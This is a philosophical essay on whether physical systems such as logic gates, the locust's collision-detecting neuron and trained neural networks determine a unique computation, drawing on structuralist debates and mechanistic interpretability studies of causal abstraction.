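Tucker thinks AND and OR are two notations for the one computation that gate G performs. Fresco and colleagues think they are two functions and that G's voltages don't determine which one it computes. Both accept the same table of voltages, but they disagree about which relabellings leave a computation unchanged. The answer affects how we count all Boolean functions.

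### Sixteen, ten, five or four

A Boolean function with two inputs, A and B, gives an output for each of four pairs of values. Each output can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. Six of them are AND, OR, XOR and their negations, NAND, NOR and XNOR. Another six ignore at least one input. Two of these always return 0 or always return 1, and the other four return A, B, not A or not B. The remaining four functions are "A and not B", "B and not A", "A or not B" and "B or not A".

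| What we may relabel | Functions that count as the same | Number of computations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 16 |
| 0 and 1 on every wire at once | always 0, always 1; AND, OR; NAND, NOR; XOR, XNOR; A and not B, A or not B; B and not A, B or not A; the functions A, B, not A and not B each stand alone | 10 |
| 0 and 1 on each wire separately | always 0, always 1; A, not A; B, not B; XOR, XNOR; the remaining eight | 5 |
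| 0 and 1 on each wire separately, and which input is which | always 0, always 1; A, not A, B, not B; XOR, XNOR; the remaining eight | 4 |

A mathematician who defines a function as a set of ordered pairs will count sixteen, and so will Curtis-Trudel once someone has fixed a labelling scheme. Tucker's view of AND and OR fits the count of ten.

Anyone who counts ten treats gate G and the mirror gate as performing the same computation, but this doesn't mean an engineer could replace one with the other. A machine will work as before if we replace every gate with its mirror image and exchange high and low in every signal, but it will probably fail if we replace only one gate.

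Engineers often do something similar to relabelling each wire separately. For example, a chip's reset signal may count as "on" when its voltage is low, even though most of the chip's other signals count as "on" when high. But with separate labels, identical gates can end up with different names. Suppose one G gate feeds another, and high means 1 everywhere except on the wire between them. The first gate is then a NAND gate, and the second computes "B and not A", where A is the signal from the first. To give identical gates the same name wherever they appear, we need one convention for the whole circuit, as Fresco and colleagues require.

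The count of four comes from circuit design, where engineers call two functions NPN-equivalent if they can turn one into the other by negating inputs, permuting inputs or negating the output. As Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GNN-NPN*, engineers who have a good circuit for one function can get a circuit for any equivalent function by rearranging the inputs and adding or removing inverters (NOT gates). Design software therefore needs to store only one circuit for each class. Under the paper's rule for choosing a representative, NOR represents AND's class.

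An inverter is a physical component, though, while relabelling a wire adds nothing to a circuit. So this practice commits engineers only to the view that AND and NOR circuits are easy to convert into each other, not that AND and NOR are the same computation.

Even this generous rule treats most functions as different when there are more inputs. Sloane's *Number of NPN-equivalence classes of Boolean functions of n or fewer variables* gives 14 classes for three inputs, 222 for four and 616,126 for five. With *n* inputs there are 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> × *n*! ways to relabel, so a class of five-input functions can contain at most 7,680 of the more than four billion that exist.

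Once we have sorted G's voltages into low and high, an observer has limited freedom in interpreting the gate. Someone who uses one convention throughout can choose between AND and OR, and someone who relabels each wire separately can choose among eight functions. Nobody can turn G into an XOR gate by relabelling its wires, because G gives one output in three of the four cases and the other output in only one, whereas XOR gives each output in two cases. These limits qualify a stronger conclusion that some people draw from gates like G, that computational structure has significance only for an observer. *From Maps to Metabolism* draws this conclusion, following an account by Spencer and colleagues on which computation is the behaviour of a physical system under an interpretation.

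### Relabelling whole states

We can relabel a machine in more ways if we rename its overall states instead of the values on its wires. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) starts with an AND gate and an OR gate connected in a loop, and shows that a COPY gate and an OR gate can go through the same pattern of states under different names.

We can check this with a loop in which each gate reads both gates' outputs. In the table, the left digit of the original state is the AND gate's output and the right digit is the OR gate's.

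| State of the AND/OR pair | Next state | New name for the state | New name for the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 01 |

Under the new names, the left digit never changes, so a COPY gate can produce it. The right digit becomes 1 whenever either digit was 1, which is OR. The AND gate is gone, and the OR gate no longer influences the other gate.

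If an isomorphism between whole states is enough to make two computations the same, the two machines perform the same computation. But the new left digit is 1 exactly when the two old digits differ, so no single wire in the original machine carries it. Chalmers requires each digit to have its own physical region, so he can distinguish the machines. Anyone who says that two systems compute the same thing because they share a structure therefore has to specify whether that structure includes the separate parts.

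### Why larger circuits don't remove the problem

The problem doesn't arise for NOT as long as we use one convention for the whole circuit, because exchanging 0 and 1 everywhere leaves NOT unchanged. Only four of the sixteen two-input functions have this property, called self-duality, and each ignores one of its inputs.

Self-dual functions become much rarer as the number of inputs grows. The table for a function of *n* inputs has 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows. Reversing every input pairs each row with a different row, giving 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> pairs. With three inputs, for example, 011 is paired with 100. Exchanging 0 and 1 everywhere swaps the rows in each pair and reverses their outputs, so the function stays the same exactly when the two rows in every pair have opposite outputs.

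To construct a self-dual function, we can choose either output for one row in each pair, and the output for its partner follows. This gives 2<sup>2<sup>*n*−1</sup></sup> self-dual functions out of a total of 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>. Their share is

2<sup>2<sup>*n*−1</sup></sup> / 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> = 1 / 2<sup>2<sup>*n*−1</sup></sup>.

| Inputs | All functions | Self-dual functions | Share |
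|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 |

Engineers don't choose functions at random, so we can't infer from these shares how many real circuits are self-dual. But Fresco and colleagues cite a theorem that a circuit built entirely from self-dual parts is itself self-dual. Reversing all the inputs to such a circuit reverses the output of every part that receives them, which reverses the inputs to the next parts, and so on through to the circuit's output.

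A circuit can also be self-dual even when its gates aren't. A full adder adds three one-digit binary numbers, and engineers can build it from AND, OR and XOR gates. Its ones digit is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and its carried digit is 1 when at least two are. Both functions are self-dual, so the device is an adder under either convention, even though we have to rename every gate inside it.

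Most adders no longer add correctly if we exchange the labels 0 and 1. To add two longer numbers, engineers can connect several full adders in a row, with a constant 0 as the carry into the rightmost one. After the exchange, that constant becomes 1, so the machine always gives the sum plus one. For example, when the machine turns 01 and 10 into 011, it adds 1 and 2 to get 3. Under the new labels, the same event turns 10 and 01 into 100, so 2 and 1 give 4.

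The rest of a circuit can't tell us whether G is an AND gate, because the exchange relabels the rest of the circuit too. Shagrir notes that we can extend the indeterminacy to the entire system, which is why some philosophers look outside it. A larger circuit does rule out some combinations of names. If we call G an AND gate, we have to call any mirror gate in the same circuit an OR gate.

### One device that adds or multiplies

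Numbers can be relabelled in many more ways than two values, which can only be swapped. A device that adds voltages also multiplies if we read *x* volts as, say, 10<sup>*x*</sup>, just as the earlier adder multiplied when we read its numbers as powers of 2.

The real numbers under addition are isomorphic to the positive real numbers under multiplication. Someone who counts AND and OR as the same computation because relabelling turns one into the other should therefore count this addition and this multiplication as the same computation too.

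The relabelling doesn't work for all whole numbers. We can reach every positive whole number by adding 1s, but we can't reach them all by multiplying a single number by itself, because there are infinitely many primes. So a till that adds whole numbers of pence can multiply only powers of a single number, such as 10, 100 and 1,000, however we relabel it.

Giving the device a second operation also limits the relabelling. Suppose a machine has one circuit that adds voltages and another that multiplies them. Given 2 and 3, the circuits return 5 and 6. On the logarithmic reading, the inputs are 100 and 1,000. The adding circuit returns their product, 100,000, but the multiplying circuit returns 1,000,000, which is 100 to the power of 3. We can still read the machine this way, but the circuits haven't exchanged roles, because the multiplying circuit doesn't add.

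AND and OR gates swap roles when we swap 0 and 1, but no relabelling could make addition and multiplication circuits swap roles. Multiplying any number by 0 gives 0, and no number has a similar effect in addition. We can therefore tell from the structure of the machine with two arithmetical circuits that they do different jobs, even if we can't tell from it which numbers the voltages stand for.

### Whether 0 must equal 1

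The philosopher F. T. Doherty argues that structural views face a worse problem than indeterminacy. Her argument in *Computational Individuation* is aimed mainly at "pure" structuralists, who identify digits only by their roles in a system's causal structure and don't appeal to purpose or content. It goes roughly as follows:

1. If the structure of gate G determined which digit was which, it would also determine whether G computes AND or OR.
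2. It doesn't determine whether G computes AND or OR, so it doesn't determine which digit is which.
3. This is because we can exchange the digits and preserve the structure, so they have the same structural role.
4. For a pure structuralist, digits with the same structural role are the same digit.
5. So 0 and 1 are the same digit, and binary computation is impossible.

Philosophers of mathematics have a similar argument about the complex numbers. Both *i* and −*i* are square roots of −1, and a correct calculation stays correct if we replace *i* with −*i* throughout. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + *i*) = 5 + 5*i* becomes (2 − *i*)(3 − *i*) = 5 − 5*i*. If numbers are only positions in a structure, nothing seems to distinguish *i* from −*i*. But they can't be equal, because then 2*i* would be 0.

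Replacing *i* with −*i* leaves addition as addition and multiplication as multiplication, but exchanging 0 and 1 turns AND into OR, as Doherty notes in the proof. Exchanging the digits therefore preserves a system's structure only if we can also exchange the gates.

We can't do that with gate G alone. When G's two inputs differ, its output is low. Whichever digit we assign to low is therefore the one G outputs when its inputs differ, so a structuralist can distinguish the two digits without measuring any voltages.

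In a NOT gate, the two digits have the same structural role, since each leads to the other, but the gate clearly computes NOT. So neither indeterminacy about the function nor indiscernibility of the digits implies the other. The two problems can occur together when every gate has a counterpart. For example, if G and the mirror gate share two inputs, we can exchange low and high, exchange the gates, and get the same arrangement back. Doherty's proof concerns a system of this sort, with NOT, AND and OR.

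Doherty makes a similar objection to Coelho Mollo, who groups voltages by how the whole device responds to them. She writes the table for a gate like G using "EC1" for the low group and "EC2" for the high one, then swaps the names and concludes that the groups have the same functional profile. But mixed inputs give EC1 in the original table and EC2 in the new one. If the new table describes the same gate, mixed inputs still give a low voltage, and only the name of the low group has changed. If the names keep their meanings, the new table describes the mirror gate. Doherty places her gate in a system where everything has a counterpart, and the groups may well be interchangeable there, but the gate's table doesn't show that they are.

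### The reply from Hilbert

Doherty and Dewhurst (2022), in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation*, reject the argument's fourth step. They accept that 0 and 1 can be structurally indiscernible but deny that this makes them identical. The step relies on the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things with all the same properties are one thing. The philosopher Max Black challenged this principle by imagining a symmetrical universe containing only two exactly similar spheres.

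Structuralists need a reason to reject the principle other than that it causes them trouble. Doherty and Dewhurst find one in the mathematician David Hilbert, who thought that a theory's axioms define a structure and leave open what its basic terms refer to. To show that his axioms for geometry were consistent, he read "point" as a pair of real numbers and "line" as a ratio of three. He also held that if a set of axioms is consistent, the structure it defines exists. We can consistently add "there are two square roots of −1" to the axioms of arithmetic, so there are two, even if the structure doesn't distinguish them. Doherty and Dewhurst compare them to the equal sides of an isosceles triangle, which change places when we turn the triangle over but are still two sides.

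They treat computers in the same way. An abstract description of a binary machine may require two digits, an AND gate and an OR gate. A physical machine can implement it by having two kinds of signal and two gates that interact in the right way. It doesn't matter which gate we call AND, as long as we call the other one OR. An engineer designing a machine can decide which is which, and one studying an unfamiliar machine has nothing further to discover after matching its parts to the abstract description.

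Doherty and Dewhurst are right that we can have two digits without being able to say which is which, but there may be an easier way to show this. The philosopher James Ladyman pointed out that *i* is the additive inverse of −*i* but not of itself, so the two must be distinct. Similarly, a NOT gate turns each digit into the other and never into itself. Doherty and Dewhurst prefer Hilbert's approach because Ladyman's doesn't work for every mathematical structure, but Ladyman's does work for binary digits in any machine with a NOT gate.

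Their reply is less helpful when a gate has no counterpart, as in the Texas Instruments chip, which contains four identical gates and no other kind. Doherty and Dewhurst say that gate G can implement either AND or OR, but not both at once. This makes sense in a machine with both kinds of gate, because there are two roles to fill. With only one kind, it's simpler to say that the gate has a single structure for which we have two names, which is the view on which there are ten computations.

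### What would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about what it takes to compute AND, so measuring gate G won't help.

"True" and "false" may just be names for two different digits. In that case AND and OR are the same computation, since each combines digits so that the output is always the same digit when the inputs differ. Alternatively, truth may have a special role, as it does in logic, where a valid argument can lead from false premises to a true conclusion but never from true premises to a false one. We also normally assert what we think is true. On this view, a gate computes AND only if something makes one of its states count as true.

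Suppose two offices use identical copies of G to check compound statements. A high voltage means "true" in the first office and "false" in the second. The first office can therefore use its gate to check whether two statements are both true, and the second can use its gate to check whether at least one is true. We need the table for AND to explain why the first office gets correct answers, and the table for OR to explain why the second does.

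A defender of the semantic view can say that these explanations are about computation, so the gates perform different computations. A structuralist can answer that the offices put the same computation to different uses, much as people could use one program to play chess or simulate a war. To choose between these views, we have to decide whether a theory of computation should explain why the answers are correct, or only how the machine produces them.

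The structural answer seems better for comparing mechanisms, since a technician could move a gate from one office to the other without changing how it worked. But the same reasoning applies to the circuit that adds or multiplies, so a structuralist who counts AND and OR as one computation must also say that "it adds" and "it multiplies" can describe the same computation. That is harder to accept if, like Egan, we distinguish computational mechanisms by the mathematical functions they compute.

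## How researchers decide which computation a brain or neural network performs

Neuroscientists studying the locust's escape neuron have a practical reason to ask whether it adds or multiplies. Because nobody designed the neuron, they have had to rely on experiments. People design artificial neural networks, but training sets the connection strengths, so the designers often don't know how a finished network works. Researchers trying to find out face much the same question as the neuroscientists, but they can record and change every part of the network.

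### A neuron that tracks approaching objects

The locust's neuron, the lobula giant movement detector, fires faster and faster as an object approaches, then slows down just before the collision. Jones and Gabbiani (2012) report in *Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree* that the firing rate peaks a fixed delay after the object's image reaches a certain angular size on the eye, whatever the object's size, speed or texture. A locust could therefore use the peak to time its escape.

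About 15,000 connections excite the neuron, and their activity depends on how fast the edges of the image move. About 1,000 others inhibit it, and their activity depends on how large the image is. The neuroscientist Fabrizio Gabbiani and his group considered whether the neuron adds these signals, with the inhibitory signal counting as negative, or multiplies them.

A little geometry shows why the difference matters. Suppose a square object moves straight towards the eye, and let *R* be half its width divided by its speed. When the image is θ wide, each of its edges moves at an angular speed of

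ψ = sin²(θ/2) / *R*.

In the multiplicative model, the firing rate is proportional to ψ × e<sup>−αθ</sup>, where α is a positive constant. This equals

sin²(θ/2) × e<sup>−αθ</sup> / *R*.

Dividing by *R* changes the height of the peak but not the angle at which it occurs. The peak occurs when tan(θ/2) = 1/α. If α is 4.7, with θ in radians, the image is 24 degrees wide at the peak, whatever the object's size and speed. In a simple additive model, the rate would be ψ − βθ, where β is another constant. *R* would affect only the first term, so the angle at the peak would change with the object's size and speed.

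Fresco and colleagues recount that Gabbiani's group found that additive combinations could not fit the neuron's firing rates. The recordings favoured multiplication, so the group then looked for a mechanism that could multiply.

The neuron could compute ψ × e<sup>−αθ</sup> using logarithms, as a slide rule does. The natural logarithm of this product is ln ψ − αθ, so the neuron could take the logarithm of the speed signal, subtract a multiple of the size signal, and exponentiate the result.

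Different evidence supports each stage. When the researchers used a drug to block the neuron's inhibitory inputs, it fired faster and peaked later, which suggests that the two signals meet inside the neuron rather than before it. Jones and Gabbiani then used recordings from cells along the visual pathway to simulate 2,674 inputs to a computer model of the neuron. In these simulations, the logarithmic compression took place in the dendrites, the branches that receive the neuron's inputs. The exponential stage occurs where the neuron generates spikes, because a small rise in voltage there produces a disproportionate rise in firing. But in seven of ten neurons, a third power fitted the relation between voltage and firing rate better than an exponential did.

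The claim that the neuron multiplies is therefore an idealisation. Keil (2015) shows in *Dendritic Pooling of Noisy Threshold Processes Can Explain Many Properties* that a competing model that pools many noisy signals, each with its own threshold, also predicts many of the neuron's responses.

Researchers have since found that the neuron does more than combine speed and size. *Biophysics of object segmentation in a collision-detecting neuron* (Dewell and Gabbiani, 2018) reports that it can detect whether an approaching image is spatially coherent, and that blocking one type of membrane channel abolishes this ability and impairs the animal's escape. *Contrast polarity-specific mapping improves efficiency of neuronal computation for collision detection* (Dewell, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) examines how the layout of inputs on the dendrites contributes to this ability. The formula for a solid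 square has no term for coherence, so the function researchers attribute to the neuron depends partly on which images they have shown it.

### The place where the signals meet

Fresco and colleagues claim that there is no fact about whether the "merge zone", where the two signals come together, adds or multiplies. To assess this claim, suppose that at some moment the speed signal should contribute a factor of 8 and the size signal a factor of ¼. The table describes the same voltages in two ways, using base-2 logarithms for simplicity.

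| Part of the neuron | Voltages read as ordinary numbers | Voltages read as logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Dendrites | turn 8 and ¼ into their logarithms, 3 and −2 | pass on 8 and ¼ in a new code |
| Merge zone | adds 3 and −2 to get 1 | multiplies 8 by ¼ to get 2 |
| Spike-generating zone | raises 2 to the power of 1 to get 2 | passes on 2 in the original code |

Both columns begin and end with the same numbers, so no measurement of the neuron's voltages or firing could give a reason to choose one over the other. Fresco and colleagues think the surrounding stages determine that the neuron multiplies when the locust is avoiding a collision, but might determine that it adds in another task, such as responding to an object moving away.

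One could also argue that the surrounding stages favour addition even when the locust is avoiding a collision. The middle column explains how a neuron manages to multiply by breaking the task into three simpler steps, whereas the right-hand column leaves the multiplication as a single unexplained step. But if we want to know why the neuron's peak comes at a fixed angle, the right-hand column is at least as useful, because it tracks the quantities whose product matters. The experiments therefore don't refute Fresco and colleagues' claim that the merge zone has no single function, though they do give us reasons to prefer one description for a given explanation.

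In *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir defend the use of such reasons. They compare the problem with the underdetermination of theories by evidence, which occurs when the same data fit several theories. Scientists still choose between physical theories in such cases, for example by preferring one that is simpler or fits better with what they already know. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that the same methods can rationally single out one computational description, even if the physical facts alone don't.

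This is a good defence of what neuroscientists do. We already rely on such judgements when we say that the neuron multiplies, since an exponential isn't the curve that best fits most of the neurons. But choosing between Keil's model and the logarithmic model is different from choosing between the two columns of the table. The models describe different mechanisms, so a new experiment could show that one of them is wrong. The columns describe the same mechanism and agree about every possible experiment on it, so we can have good reasons to prefer one without any evidence that the other is false.

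### Swapping activations in a small network

An artificial neural network consists of units that hold numbers, called activations. Each unit multiplies the activations of earlier units by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm the trained network uses.

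*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates a common method with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons gave the same result.

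The example network has four inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub>, two layers of four units each, and one output. The units in the first layer compute *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>, and replace any negative result with 0. If the inputs are all 0s and 1s, the first two units have equal outputs exactly when the first pair of inputs matches, and the other two have equal outputs exactly when the second pair matches. The remaining weights make the network's output 0 for "yes" and slightly above 0 for "no".

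We can use an interchange intervention to test whether the first two units carry the result of the first comparison. We run the network on one input while giving those units the activations they had on another.

| Run | Inputs | First layer | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | match | match | yes |
| Donor | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | differ | differ | yes |
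| Original, with first two units from donor | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | differ | match | no |

The network outputs "yes" in both ordinary runs but "no" after the swap. The algorithm also outputs "no" if we change the result of its first comparison from "match" to "differ" and leave the second alone. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

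An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network, in the basic sense, if we can match each of the algorithm's variables with a separate group of units so that intervening on the variable always has the same effect as intervening on the units. This definition develops Chalmers's idea that each part of a computational state needs its own physical region.

Trained networks are rarely organized so neatly. A network might record the result of one comparison in the sum of two units' activations and the result of the other in their difference, so that neither unit carries either result by itself. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow us to redescribe the activations before grouping them, provided the redescription, which they call a translation, is one-to-one and so loses no information. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of some permitted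 translation of it. They report that earlier research found no suitable groups of units in a network trained for the pairs task, but that rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal the algorithm.

Whether a circuit counts as implementing an algorithm then depends on which translations we permit. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that compares the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and copies that answer to its output. It has no component for the second comparison, but its two intermediate values are the same exactly when the second pair matches, so a translation can recover that comparison. To change the result of the first comparison from "match" to "differ", we would have to hold one component at "differ" and rewire another so that it responded only to the second pair. Many people would say that this circuit solves the task in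 a different way. Geiger and colleagues count it as implementing the original algorithm if we permit such translations, although they doubt that the algorithm would be a good explanation of how the circuit works.

### What is left for representation

Shagrir uses what a system's states represent to help determine its computation, while Geiger and colleagues mostly go in the opposite direction. They assume that the inputs and outputs represent something, such as shapes and the answer "yes", and suggest that the states in between represent what they do largely because of their causal role. For example, a group of units represents that two faces have the same expression if it carries information about this, the system uses that information to do the task, and the units can sometimes misrepresent it.

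The last condition causes a difficulty. Suppose a network handles every pair correctly except one, which it treats as matching when it doesn't match. The network misrepresents this pair if we describe it as running an algorithm that gets every pair right. But a more complicated algorithm, with an exception built in for that pair, fits the network perfectly, and on that description the network makes no mistake. The calculator that answers 5 to 2 + 2 raises the same problem, but here the problem concerns a system's internal workings. Geiger and colleagues reply that we may have reason to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well, perhaps because the larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. Their account therefore needs more than causal structure to explain misrepresentation.

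They leave open the possibility of allowing only translations that respect what the system represents. But if content comes from causal role, this restriction has the same circularity that Piccinini saw in the semantic view, so using it would require an independent theory of content.

### When the mapping can be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we permit every one-to-one translation of each layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any neural network that meets five conditions:

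1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The result covers interventions that use values the network could reach from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally test. It holds largely because of the second condition. If a layer preserves everything about the input, the value of any variable in any algorithm can be recovered from that layer. Chalmers's impostors, which keep a list of all their inputs, work for the same reason. The translation can also assign each artificial combination of values to a set of activations that happens to produce the required output. The result is more troubling than Putnam's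 argument about the rock, because the interventions test what would happen if the network's states were different.

Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such translations in practice. They trained small networks on the pairs task, with each object given as a list of four numbers, until the networks were more than 99% accurate. Linear translations, such as rotations, matched the early layers to the algorithm that makes two comparisons, but were substantially less accurate in the third layer. Researchers might conclude from this that the comparisons happen early. However, a more flexible, non-linear translation was nearly perfect in all three layers, so its accuracy gave no evidence about where the comparisons happen. It was also over 80% accurate on an untrained network with random weights.

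A second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that determines the order of the names and uses it to pick one. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. Yet flexible translations matched the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. In the largest model, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. With linear translations, the match improved roughly as the model's performance on the task did.

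An untrained model can't complete the sentences, so it probably doesn't contain an algorithm for completing them. More likely, the translation has learned to complete them itself. Training adjusts the translation until the swaps produce the right answers, and a powerful enough translation can compute those answers from whatever information the model's activations preserve. In support of this explanation, Sutter and colleagues found that a translation had low accuracy on names that weren't in its training data.

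Allowing only linear translations would avoid these results, but it isn't clear what justifies the restriction. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use the direction of an activation pattern to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Researchers who allowed only linear translations would miss this. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match. They recommend linear translations where there is independent reason to think that a network stores the relevant information linearly.

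### Implementation without explanation

In their reply to Sutter and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that the network implements every algorithm in question, because each translation provides a way to manipulate the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would. But they argue that not every such claim explains much. A good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training.

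Suppose a child succeeds at the pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows pointing up and down. If the child fails, we have probably attributed the wrong algorithm. Similarly, we learn little about how a language model completes sentences from a translation that works only for the names used to find it.

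Geiger and colleagues also point out that the required translations are complex, and say that Sutter and colleagues couldn't learn them even with powerful methods. This is true of one algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation. But the flexible translations worked very well for the algorithm with two comparisons and the one for names. The difficulty of finding a translation therefore can't exclude all the unwanted cases, and the appeal to new inputs is the stronger part of the reply.

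This reply separates the question of which algorithms a network implements from the question of which of them explains what it does. The earlier criteria tended to combine the two. Geiger and colleagues are permissive about the first question and demanding about the second. Curtis-Trudel similarly combines a permissive view of implementation with a demanding standard for labelling schemes. The disagreement with a stricter theorist such as Piccinini is then partly about whether the permissive relation should be called "implementation". If an untrained network can implement an algorithm for a task it can't do, the relation is implementation only in a weak sense.

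### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Flexible translations are only one source of trouble. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check candidate explanations exhaustively. They trained one network, with two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, to compute XOR. They then used two standard strategies to explain how it does so.

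With the first strategy, they looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to describe every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, counting some of its activations as 0 and the others as 1. They found an average of 535.8 such descriptions per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

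With the second strategy, they started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So the intervention test also didn't identify a single algorithm or a single place in the network where it runs.

Méloux and colleagues always gave the label 1 to the same side of the boundary, so exchanging 0 and 1 adds nothing to these totals, and the ambiguity in gate G doesn't explain the surplus. Much of the surplus comes from the ambiguity in the three-level gate. For example, they list two places to divide the activations of a unit in another of their XOR networks.

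| Network's inputs | Unit's activation | Divided at 0.151 | Divided at 0.397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | low | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | high | 1 | 1 |

The unit indicates whether the network's inputs are the same if we divide its activations at 0.151, and whether both inputs are 1 if we divide them at 0.397. Both descriptions fit into a complete explanation of how the network computes XOR. Shagrir invented the three-level gate to make a philosophical point, but training produced something very similar in this network.

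Some of the other descriptions differ only in cases that never occur. The unit in the table receives signals from two earlier units, which we can label NAND and NOR. NOR is never 1 when NAND is 0, so two gates whose outputs differ only for that combination describe the unit equally well. Chalmers's definition requires the rules to hold for such combinations too, so an experimenter could try to rule out one of the gates by forcing the earlier units into that combination. But the experimenter would first have to decide which activations count as that combination.

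Some of these explanations may be compatible. A network may contain two circuits that each compute XOR, just as an aeroplane may have two engines, either of which could keep it in the air. Méloux and colleagues count explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which is too strict if the network contains some redundancy. Their case for incompatibility is stronger where two explanations assign different gates to the same unit.

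Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other networks. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one with the second. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates.

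These networks are tiny, and language models may be different. But Méloux and colleagues found some evidence that scale alone doesn't solve the problem. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, examined only its last few layers, and found 3,209 circuits that worked. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good enough reason to reject an otherwise successful explanation.

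Researchers also ask whether we need a single explanation of what a network computes. Physicists can describe a pendulum using Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's and get the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may be equally good. But that doesn't settle whether a network and a person add by the same method, because the network may match the person on one explanation and not on another.

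### Which criteria come under pressure

The results are most damaging to the view that two systems perform the same computation if they go through the same sequence of abstract states. Any such view needs a rule for matching physical states with abstract ones, and these studies show that a rule can pass demanding causal tests and still match one network with several algorithms. Chalmers required each variable to have its own units. That requirement would exclude Sutter and colleagues' translations, but it would also exclude the trained network in which a simple rotation revealed the algorithm, and that network does seem to implement it.

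Anderson and Piccinini face a similar choice, since they don't let physical states carry more information about a computation than the abstract states do. If no two inputs produce the same activations, every layer of a network carries complete information about its input, which is far more than "the first pair matches". Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, different inputs almost certainly produce different activations in untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Anderson and Piccinini could answer that only one variable within the layer has to satisfy the condition, but they would then need to say whether a rotated combination of activations counts as a physical variable, and whether a complicated non-linear one does.

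Appeals to purpose do better with untrained networks. Training preserves connections because of their effect on a network's answers, somewhat as natural selection preserves the parts of an animal. An untrained language model has no such history, so a defender of the teleological view can deny that it has the purpose of tracking the order of names. The view is less helpful for trained networks. The XOR network was rewarded only for its final answers, and all the explanations Méloux and colleagues found account for those answers equally well. Choosing between them would require a reason to think that training favoured one intermediate step over another.

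Someone who identifies computations by their inputs and outputs can accept all these findings, since they are all explanations of XOR. Dewhurst can accept them too, because he would identify a physical network's computation by its physical states and not by any of the algorithms we match with them. But interpretability researchers want to know how the network gets from its inputs to its answer, in terms that could also apply to a different network or a brain, and neither position answers that question.

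When descriptions fit equally well, these researchers usually look for one that also works in cases they didn't use to find it. This test counts against the translation that failed on new names, and gives some support to the linear translations that have predicted how language models handle variations of a task. It can't distinguish between the two interpretations of the locust's merge zone, because they make the same predictions for every object that could approach the animal.

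## What each criterion implies for conscious minds

Computational functionalism is the view that a system is conscious because it performs the right computation. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste chocolate. If the view is true, two systems that perform the same computation have the same kind of experience, so a criterion for sameness of computation also determines which systems have the same kind of experience.

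Chalmers supports a version of this view by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person's behaviour and the organisation of the brain stay the same throughout. Chalmers finds it implausible that experience would slowly fade, and concludes that it depends on the brain's organisation rather than its material.

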